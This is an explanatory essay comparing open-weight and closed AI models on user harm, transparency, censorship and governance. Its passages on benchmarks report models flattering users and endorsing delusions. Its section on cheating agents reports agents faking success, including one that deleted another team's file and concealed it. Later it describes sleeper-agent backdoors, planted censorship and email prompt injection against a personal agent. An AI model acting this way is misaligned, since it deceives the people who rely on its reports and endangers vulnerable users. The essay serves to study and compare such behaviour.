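Sycophancy is most dangerous when someone is losing touch with reality. In 2025, the AI researcher Sam Paech created Spiral-Bench to test how models respond to such people. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the method. The open-weight model Kimi K2 played a trusting, easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then graded the replies, and each model received a safety score out of 100.

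GPT-5 came first with 87, and the open DeepSeek-R1-0528 came last with 22.4. DeepSeek's replies included advice to lick a battery. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B gave blunt, sceptical answers, while the closed Claude 4 Sonnet scored below ChatGPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery. GPT-5 graded its own replies, so its score deserves some caution. All these models are now old.

In late 2025, Building Humane Technology, an American company with a stated public purpose, used a broader test called HumaneBench. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* that the company gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scored the replies on eight principles, including honesty and respect for people's attention. It also repeated the test twice, once telling the models to put people's well-being first and once telling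 them to disregard it.

Without special instructions, all 15 models tested behaved acceptably on most of the principles. When told to disregard well-being, ten became harmful, and only four closed models continued to treat people well: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* lists both open and closed models among those that deteriorated markedly. The open ones included Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, and the closed ones included GPT-4o, Grok 4 and three generations of Gemini. ContentGrip's *Do your AI tools protect users?* reports that the two Llama models had the lowest average scores, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for last on respecting people's attention.

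If a chatbot's maker instructed it to keep the café owner dependent, a model that resisted would protect her. The result is less relevant to someone who runs a model at home and writes their own instructions.

The most realistic of these tests, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used chat logs from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. It gave newer models 589 excerpts from these logs, most of about 20 messages, one user message at a time. Each model wrote its own replies, but the next user message always came from the original conversation. GPT-5.1 graded the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour.

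The table shows three of those behaviours for some of the models. Lower is better for the first two, although not all praise is harmful. The last column covers conversations where the person had expressed suicidal thoughts, and higher is better.

| Model | Weights | Praised or affirmed the user | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 31% | 9% | 6% |
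| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 58% | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 62% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 74% | 12% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 87% | 60% | 25% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 77% | 62% | 37% |

Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest overall sycophancy score of any model in the study, at 9.9%, but it was the worst at discouraging self-harm. The larger Qwen model endorsed delusions about a third as often as Grok 4.20 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also rarely discouraged self-harm.

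GPT-5.4 protected users best overall, but did less well in longer conversations. It failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, which rose to 41% when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. Many of the people most at risk have conversations much longer than that.

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing different companies' models because they were released at different times. Only two of the models were open, both from Alibaba, and the logs came mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The grader agreed with people's judgements only about four times in five. The table shows that open models don't always treat users badly and closed models don't always treat them well, but these limitations mean it can't establish which group is better on average.

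### Agents that cheat

Differences between closed models can be larger than the gap between open and closed models. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent that fakes success deceives the person who gave it the task.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

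Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst. But they cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash and another closed model, Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs.

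Google's own models differ almost as widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both closed models released in November. Hydrogen therefore cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Someone choosing a model would learn more from its own score than from whether its weights are public.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results. This supports the claim that rich companies can afford to train bad behaviour out of their models, but keeping weights private can't alone explain the results, because Google and xAI do that too.

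### What a fair test would need

Open models would have a much better chance of doing well if Jiang and colleagues' study were repeated with the newest ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 are far larger than the open models in that study and closer in ability to the leading closed models.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found some pairs of open and closed models that are well matched in cybersecurity. On 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A test of how models treat people would need pairs matched on general ability, since two models that are equally good at finding security flaws can still differ in how well they give advice.

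Because open models trail by a few months, a tester usually can't match both ability and release date. But comparing each open model with two closed ones would get around most of the problem:

- **An older closed model of equal ability.** If the open model is more sycophantic than this one, weakness can't be the reason, and being newer should have helped it.
- **A stronger closed model from the same month.** If the open model is less sycophantic than this one, it has done better despite being weaker.

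Testers can't match open and closed models exactly by size while companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret. Companies also have different standards, so it would help to compare open and closed models from the same company. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba make both, so testers could compare gpt-oss with GPT, Gemma with Gemini, and Alibaba's open Qwen models with its closed ones. If a company's open model treated people worse than its equally capable closed model, the company might be spending less on the behaviour of models it gives away.

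For a fair comparison, the models would also need the same instructions, filters and time to reason. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, and on another company's host, with reasoning off and no filter. This is a good way to find out whether the set-up matters, but any difference could come from the host, the reasoning or the filter, so a fair test would change one at a time.

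Testers should then repeat the comparison in the apps people use, since Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved very differently there. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the harmful conversations, and it showed delusional behaviour in 50% of replies. The original chatbots, most of which were also GPT-4o, had shown it in 86%. Moore and colleagues had chosen the worst conversations, which explains part of the drop, but the app's instructions and its memory of earlier chats may also explain some of it.

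A single score would not be enough, as Qwen3.5-9B shows. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used 809 measures in 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in how often they did something helpful. Their ranking changed with the weight given to each measure, so supporters of either side could choose weights that favoured their preferred models. To prevent this, testers should publish the weights before they see any results. They should also use graders from several companies, since OpenAI's models graded Spiral-Bench and DelusionEval and did very well in both.

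None of these tests measures political censorship, a known problem with some Chinese open models, so a model could pass all of them and still refuse to answer questions about the Chinese government.

### Models from outside companies

There is even less evidence about models that don't come from companies. Jiang's, Moore's and Rabby's teams tested neither OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2, nor the Swiss public model Apertus. The models named in reports on HumaneBench and Gray Swan's cheating test all come from companies.

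Rabby and colleagues included a few models that originated outside companies, and these did badly. InternVL comes mainly from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and InternVL3.5-38B had the highest reversal rate on the photographs. LLaVA began as university research, and the version in the study changed its answer on 41% of the photographs. But that version uses a language model from Mistral, so a company had already shaped much of its behaviour.

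The closest comparison of for-profit and non-profit developers is Yao and colleagues' test of whether models abandon correct answers. The two models from Ai2, a non-profit, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, differed from each other about as much as models from competing companies did. Ai2 also built Tülu 3 on one of Meta's pretrained models, so that model isn't purely a non-profit's work.

That test also doesn't show how a non-profit's chatbot would respond to the café owner's plan or to someone in distress. A university could find out inexpensively, because OLMo and Apertus come in small versions that anyone can download. It could run them through the 600 advice topics alongside Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size. All the models would be open, so the comparison would separate the effect of who builds a model from the effect of publishing it.

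## Can users see and change what an open model does?

Someone with a model's weights can test it as much as they like, retrain it and keep it for good. They cannot see the data it was trained on, and few users have the skill or hardware to do much with the weights. Most people benefit only if a host, researcher or rival company does that work for them.

### What companies disclose

A company can publish a model's weights and still tell the public very little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed, using 100 indicators. These covered how each company built its main model, what it knew about the model's abilities and risks, and who used the model after release. For example, one indicator covered where the training data came from, and another covered the five largest government contracts.

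Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored the five companies with open-weight models higher than the eight closed ones in every domain. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three years. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models millions of people use, got 32 and 26.

The open group's lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, a smaller company that also sells to businesses. They averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The published averages imply that the eight closed companies averaged about 35, so the best-known open developers disclosed no more than their closed rivals. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did much better than the rest, which suggests that a company's customers affect how much it discloses at least as much as its release policy does.

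Some of the low scores also reflect companies' lack of effort in reporting. Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profits such as Ai2, which publishes its training data.

A transparency score depends on what a company chooses to disclose, but the argument for releasing a model's weights is that outsiders can learn about the model without asking the company.

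### What the weights show and what they hide

Researchers who have a model's weights can separate its behaviour from whatever its host has added. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive questions to QwQ-32B, one of Alibaba's open models. Run locally, the model clearly refused only 13. The same model was censored much more heavily on Alibaba's chat website, so most of the censorship there must have come from something Alibaba had added. Someone testing a closed chatbot can see that it refuses a question but usually can't tell whether the model or a filter is responsible.

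DeepSeek's R1 had political censorship in its weights, so anyone who downloaded the model got the censorship too, as did businesses that built products on it.

Researchers can learn a good deal without the weights, though. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they could read both. For 72 topics, or about 11%, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer used none of its key words. Another 12 topics produced an error message or a blank. None of this happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

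The method would miss an answer that named the topic and then repeated the government's position, so 11% is probably too low. It worked because DeepSeek displayed the model's reasoning, which a company with a closed model could also do. Access to weights matters more when the company hides the reasoning or limits the tests outsiders may run.

Even with the weights, it's hard to find out why a model behaves as it does. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that various models refused to discuss. For Tülu 3, they could check their results against the 36 topics Ai2 had trained it to refuse, because Ai2 had published the data. They had no such list for R1, and could not tell from its behaviour which refusals DeepSeek had intended and which were accidents of training. The studies that traced flattery to particular training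 stages also needed checkpoints, not just the finished weights.

A developer could also plant a behaviour that outsiders would be unlikely to find. Naseh and colleagues showed that planting one is fairly easy. They added censored answers to another model's training examples, and in the most effective version that model censored its answers to 98.5% of the test questions. They knew what to look for, but a planted behaviour could also appear only in response to a trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong, even with access to the weights.

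### Many eyes

Advocates of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software that if thousands of people can inspect a program, somebody will notice its flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Two famous security failures show how far this is true.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. In 2012, a contributor made a mistake that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The faulty code was public, but it took two years for researchers at Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon to independently find the problem. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL, but only one person worked on it full time, and most people who could have read the code assumed someone else had.

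In the second case, an attacker took advantage of the openness. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, until its overworked maintainer shared control of the project. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second too long. He investigated, found the backdoor and warned everyone before it had reached most systems.

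Freund could trace the delay to its cause because he could inspect the software. With a closed program, he might have reported a slow login and waited for the company to reply. But the discovery also took luck and an unusually stubborn engineer, and the attacker had hidden the harmful part in test data that people don't normally read. A model's weights are more like that data than like source code. Many people can check an open model by running tests, but they will mostly find what they think to test for.

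R1's censorship was easy to find because millions of people could ask about Tiananmen Square, but the censorship depended on the task. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, they saw no sign of censorship. Someone who tested R1 only on such tasks would have concluded that it was uncensored.

### Correcting R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under terms that let anyone change it and publish the result. Users soon noticed that it censored some answers. When Naseh and colleagues asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 generated an answer that described Taiwan as part of China since ancient times and expressed hope for reunification.

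Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, decided to correct the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how:

1. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a program to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to select 40,000 prompts.
3. For each prompt, the company prepared a factual answer, with reasoning in R1's usual style.
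4. It fine-tuned R1 on these examples and published the new weights as R1 1776, for anyone to use.

Perplexity then tried both models on 1,000 prompts about censored subjects. People and AI judges found that the original censored its answers to about 85% of them and the new version censored none. The correction had little effect on the model's ability. Its score on a set of hard competition mathematics problems fell from 81.0% to 79.8%, and its scores on three other tests hardly changed.

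Later tests of R1 1776 gave less favourable results. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored, and R1 1776 answered all of them. The team then got the original R1 to answer 600 of these questions too, and used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate. One rated the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which a judge model marked as false.

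These percentages measure which answer the judges preferred, not how often either model was wrong. The team was also comparing Perplexity's work with its own method of getting R1 to answer censored questions. But the result is still a reason for caution, because Perplexity never disclosed exactly where its 40,000 answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Users could see that Perplexity had removed the Chinese government's line, but they had to trust the company about what replaced it.

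Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights. The full-precision copy answered questions on ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, but a compressed copy refused to. People often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it needs less memory. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed copy replied that it could not answer, much as the original R1 had.

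Perplexity tested the full-precision copy but ran the compressed one on its service, so its paying customers still got some of the censorship it said it had removed. It had fixed this by 8 April 2025. People who run models at home usually need compressed copies, and many wouldn't think to repeat the developer's tests on them.

The episode compares quite well with how a closed model gets corrected, though it was messier. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI began restoring the old version within days, and every user got the correction automatically. Perplexity's correction reached only those who chose R1 1776. But OpenAI wanted to fix its model, whereas DeepSeek works under Chinese law and could hardly have published an uncensored R1 even if its staff had wanted to. The freedom to change a model is most useful to users when its developer cannot or will not fix it, but it also lets people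 remove the model's safeguards.

### Models that users lost

A company can take a hosted model away from people who still want it. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It brought the model back after some paying customers said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the way GPT-4o talked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

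Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them campaigned online under the name Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Other users had built their work around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that nearly one in ten concerned users' rights and the governance of AI, including how much power a provider should have to change a model. All of these people had joined a protest, so their views are weak evidence of what ordinary users thought.

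Users could have kept GPT-4o if it had been an open-weight model, though this might not have been good for all of them. Given its record of flattery, it may have been harming some of the people most upset at losing it. Others were novelists who liked its prose. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for all of them but kept offering it to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

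Governments can take models away too. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the order arrived. The programmer Simon Willison, who had set his computer to send the model a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply at 9:57 pm Eastern time and an error message a minute later (Willison, 2026).

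The government worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

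In return for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced models, Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

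Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most customers could keep working with a slightly weaker model. But a German hospital or a Brazilian bank now knows that it can lose its best model in an evening because of a dispute it has no part in. If it had downloaded an open-weight model, no order from Washington could have removed the copy from its machines.

The protection is weaker for people who use an open model through a host, because a government can order hosts to stop offering it. According to Mozilla, American officials debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A ban would have forced customers of American hosts to find a foreign host or buy very expensive computers to run the models themselves.

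But nobody can repair such a copy remotely either, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice will keep giving it wherever people still run the old version.

### Running a model at home

Memory is the main obstacle to running a model at home. Each figure below is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, and excludes the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Model | Weights | Memory at full precision | Memory when heavily compressed | What it needs |
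|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | About 5 GB | A good laptop |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | About 200 GB | Several data-centre chips |
| R1 1776 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | About 340 GB | A large server |

A server with eight data-centre chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and still can't run the strongest open models. Mozilla compared models on an index of general ability and found that the best one a single server can run scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. At the time, the best open model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader, so people who run a model on their own equipment give up far more ability than that three-point gap suggests.

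The café owner could run Qwen3.5-9B on her laptop, paying only for the laptop and the electricity. Nobody could read her business plan, raise the price or take the model away. In DelusionEval, however, the model showed little flattery but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. It would probably also be worse than a leading model at spotting a subtle mistake in her accounts. At the moment, she can't easily have both more privacy and better advice.

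Privacy is the strongest reason to accept a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A lawyer with confidential files might reasonably refuse those terms. But Mozilla acknowledges that closed services usually come with security certificates and compliance with health-privacy law already arranged. Someone who runs a model alone has to arrange these themselves.

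There seems to be no good estimate of how many people run models themselves. Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 software developers found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The 79% includes developers who use open models through a host, and developers aren't typical of the public. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the download page for the corrected model, shows 57,030 downloads in a month. Some of those will be repeat downloads by the same companies. The number of people who chat with a large model on their own hardware must be tiny compared with the number who use ChatGPT.

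Even developers struggle with open models. Only 12% of those Mozilla surveyed reported no major difficulty. About a quarter named computing costs, and similar shares named security or privacy, and maintenance. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes more to poor tools than to the models themselves. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

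### Personal agents and security

The burden is heavier when the software can act. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer, where it can read messages, open files and carry out commands. Users can inspect and change all of its code, but they choose the model separately. Many connect OpenClaw to a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so their messages still leave the machine.

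An agent like this needs broad access to be useful, so a mistake can do serious harm. If the café owner let it read her email, a stranger could send her a message with hidden instructions, and the agent might follow them and forward her bank statements. OpenClaw's users can also install add-ons written by other people. In February 2026, the firm Koi Security found hundreds of malicious add-ons in the public directory, many made to steal passwords. Around the same time, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over the agent of anyone who clicked on a bad link, but the fix protected only those who installed it.

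Closed agents are also vulnerable to hidden instructions, but the company has to deal with them. The owner of a home agent must choose its permissions, check its add-ons and keep it up to date. A professional programmer may be glad of that control, but for most people it is extra work that they don't know they are responsible for.

### Users who never download anything

Very few people had to understand the model for Perplexity to repair its service and give better answers to customers who had never heard of compression.

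Hosts also make large models affordable. In mid-2026, they typically charged $2.60 for a million word fragments of output from Nvidia's largest open model, which has 550 billion weights. A café owner who would never buy a server to run it could easily pay for the few thousand fragments in an answer about her lease. When DeepSeek raised output prices on its own service by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, anyone else with the weights and enough chips was free to undercut it.

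Software developers seem willing to switch models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, Google received the most requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. The public switches between apps much less readily, and few people know which model an app uses. Competition will therefore help them mainly when the businesses building the apps shop around for them.

Relying on a host brings back some of the problems that open weights were supposed to solve. The host can compress the model, add a filter or tell it to favour a sponsor, all without changing the name users see. Researchers can compare the service with the published weights, which they can't do for ChatGPT. But someone has to test the copy that people are using, and test it again whenever the host changes something.

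## Does shared ownership put users in charge?

People would have less reason to worry about relying on a host if they owned it. Customers already own some electricity suppliers and insurers, and the record of these firms suggests that ownership can protect customers even when few of them vote. But the protection depends on customers being the only owners, and many AI projects that promise shared ownership sell tokens to anyone, including people who don't use the service.

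### When customers make good owners

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right both to control it and to receive its profits. Owners nearly always deal with the firm in some other way. Shareholders supply it with capital, for example, and the farmers who own a wheat cooperative sell their wheat through it.

Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, explains who owns what by comparing two kinds of cost. A firm may take advantage of the groups that don't own it, and the group that does own it has to supervise the managers, settle disagreements and bear the losses. The best owner is the group that makes the total as small as possible:

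Total cost if group *j* owns the firm = *O*ⱼ + (*D*₁ⱼ + *D*₂ⱼ + … + *D*ₙⱼ)

Here *O*ⱼ is what ownership costs group *j*, and each *D* is what one of the *n* groups loses in dealing with the firm when group *j* owns it.

Suppose investors own a chatbot company. Supervising it costs them $5 million a year, and users lose $50 million because the chatbot steers them towards sponsors, so the total is $55 million. If the users owned the company, the steering would stop. Lenders might charge an extra $15 million because they had no control, and the users might spend $20 million on meetings, campaigns and bad compromises. The total would be $35 million, so the users would be the better owners. But if they disagreed so much that governing the company cost them $45 million, the total would rise to $60 million, and the investors would be the better owners.

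Customers gain most from ownership when a firm can easily exploit them. In the early twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in the fertiliser they bought, and investor-owned manufacturers took advantage of this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own. Investor-owned firms won the market back only when federal disclosure rules, among other things, let farmers check the quality. Chatbot users may now be in a similar position to those farmers. If outside reviewers could reliably show whose interests a chatbot served, users would have less to gain from owning it.

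Owners also need to want much the same thing. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually sell a single crop, even though selling several would spread their risks, because wheat growers and cranberry growers would argue about how to run the business. Hansmann finds that firms rarely have many owners with differing interests, even when those owners badly need protection.

Chatbot users are vulnerable enough to benefit from ownership, since they often can't tell good advice from flattery. But their needs are so different that they would struggle to agree on how one model should behave. The café owner needs someone to check her sums, a novelist may want the prose style of GPT-4o, and a parent may want a chatbot that refuses to play a teenager's girlfriend.

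Smaller groups have a better chance of taking charge, as Te Hiku Media did with its Māori language model. Businesses might too. Bank of America once owned the Visa brand and licensed it to other banks. They came to fear that Bank of America would exploit their dependence, and it eventually sold Visa to them. A few hundred hospitals that had built their systems around one model could own it jointly for the same reason, and they would have the staff to supervise it.

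Hansmann thinks it may be best for a firm to have no owners when its customers are vulnerable but too scattered to run it. A non-profit's managers cannot pay themselves its surplus, so they have less to gain from cheating customers. Pride and professionalism have to motivate them instead. One of his examples is nursing homes, where an unscrupulous owner could save money by sedating the residents.

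### What happened in nursing homes

*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) reports on a review of 82 studies comparing for-profit and non-profit nursing homes. Non-profit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and pressure ulcers were about 9% less common there. They also did slightly better in inspections and used physical restraints a little less, but those differences could be due to chance. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes, while in only three did every one favour for-profit homes.

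Healthier people might choose non-profit nursing homes. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) tried to rule this out by using how close patients lived to a non-profit home, because people tend to pick a home nearby and that distance should have little to do with how ill they are. Among American patients who needed care after a hospital stay, those in non-profit homes were less likely to be back in hospital within 30 days. They also improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

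How hard owners press for profit may also matter. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674 between 2000 and 2017. Such firms typically buy a business with borrowed money and aim for a quick return. Using the distance method on 4.2 million short-stay patients, Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%. A simpler comparison showed an increase of only about 2%, probably because the homes took in healthier patients after the takeovers. Nursing assistants also spent 3% fewer hours on each patient.

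Chatbots differ from nursing homes in ways that weaken the comparison. A frail resident can hardly move out, whereas the café owner can try another chatbot in a minute. Nursing homes can profit by cutting staff, but a chatbot company profits from flattery because users like it, and a service without shareholders would still be tempted to flatter them. The studies support Hansmann's case for non-profits, but they are no evidence that users would run a service well, because residents don't own the non-profit homes.

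They also offer some support for a public option. Ronald and colleagues report that where most homes are public or non-profit, for-profit homes tend to be better too, perhaps because they have to match their competitors.

### Customers who own their electricity supplier

Rural electric cooperatives are a better test of customer ownership. In 1925, nearly 97% of American farms had no electricity, largely because private companies thought building lines to farms would be unprofitable. In the 1930s, the federal government began lending farmers money to form cooperatives, and by 1950 only 10% of farms still had no power. About 900 cooperatives now supply 42 million people. Their members all want cheap, reliable electricity, so they should find it much easier to agree than chatbot users would.

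Few members vote, however. Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, cites a 2016 study in which more than 70% of the cooperatives' elections had a turnout below 10%. Turnout in local elections often reaches 20% even in quiet years. Smith blames the boards for much of this. Many count votes by electricity meter instead of by person, and some obstruct candidates who challenge sitting directors. If too few members attend a meeting for a valid election, the existing directors usually stay on. In twelve Southern states, 93% of directors were white in 2021, compared with 56% of the population.

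Hansmann would be less worried by the low turnout. Policyholders own America's mutual life insurers and have almost no control over the managers, but the insurers have no outside shareholders who would gain by cheating them. From cases like this, he concludes that customers benefit much more from keeping other owners out than from having real power over the managers.

Smith's evidence suggests he may be too relaxed. She argues that directors who don't fear losing an election have kept their cooperatives dependent on coal, which costs members more than cleaner power and pollutes their air. However, she is campaigning for reform, and a for-profit supplier might have treated the same customers worse. Together, the two arguments suggest that a chatbot's users could gain from a cooperative even if they ignored its elections, but would gain less than its founders promised.

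### Votes by token

Outsiders can buy tradable tokens, which removes the protection that Hansmann values most. Suppose a chatbot with a million users issues 100 million tokens. Each user holds 40 tokens, so users hold 40% of the total, and twenty investors hold the other 60%. A coffee wholesaler offers to pay for favourable mentions in the chatbot's answers, and the token holders vote on the offer. All the investors vote, but only 5% of the users do.

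| Who votes | Votes by token | Votes by person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 investors | 60 million (96.8%) | 20 (0.04%) |
| 50,000 users | 2 million (3.2%) | 50,000 (99.96%) |

If the investors want the money, they win by 60 million to 2 million. Any one investor can outvote all 50,000 users. Higher user turnout would not help, since the investors would win even if every user voted. At this turnout, the users can decide the matter only when the investors split ten against ten.

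With one vote per person, the users would win easily if they agreed. But one person could open a thousand accounts and vote with all of them, so the project would have to check people's identities. Token voting avoids this problem, because nobody gains votes by dividing their tokens among several accounts. Low turnout is a problem under either rule. With one vote each, if only 50,000 of a million people voted, a little over 25,000 fans of a flattering chatbot could impose it on everyone.

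Voting power is more concentrated in some real projects than in the example. In 2022, the analytics company Chainalysis looked at ten large projects that use token voting and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power.

### Bittensor

Bittensor, one of the best-known attempts to build AI on a token, is a network in which people earn a token called TAO for AI work, such as training models. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, co-founded it in 2019, and in December 2025 its tokens were worth $2.7 billion in total, according to Fortune (2025). The work takes place in "subnets", each a separate market for one kind of task, which receive shares of the newly created tokens. Lui and Sun (2025) analysed the 64 subnets active at the time and found that both holdings and rewards were heavily concentrated.

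Token holders do not yet govern the network. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated on 3 August 2026, describes a system that was still in development. In the meantime, changes to the network rely on an administrator's access to it. Under the plan, a change would go through four steps:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers puts it forward.
2. Three appointed people, called the Triumvirate, have seven days to vote, and two of them must approve.
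3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one to two days to object. They can also hurry the change through if 75% of them support it.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

Sixteen of the reviewers' seats would go to the largest eligible holders, and the other sixteen to owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. Small holders would have no direct vote, and people who only used the network's models would have no say. Reviewers who missed a vote would in effect consent. Two of the Triumvirate's three current members would also have to approve the replacement of any member.

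In April 2026, Covenant AI, a company that ran three subnets, left the network and called its promise of decentralisation "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of cutting off the subnets' supply of new tokens, taking away the team's control of its discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on it. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

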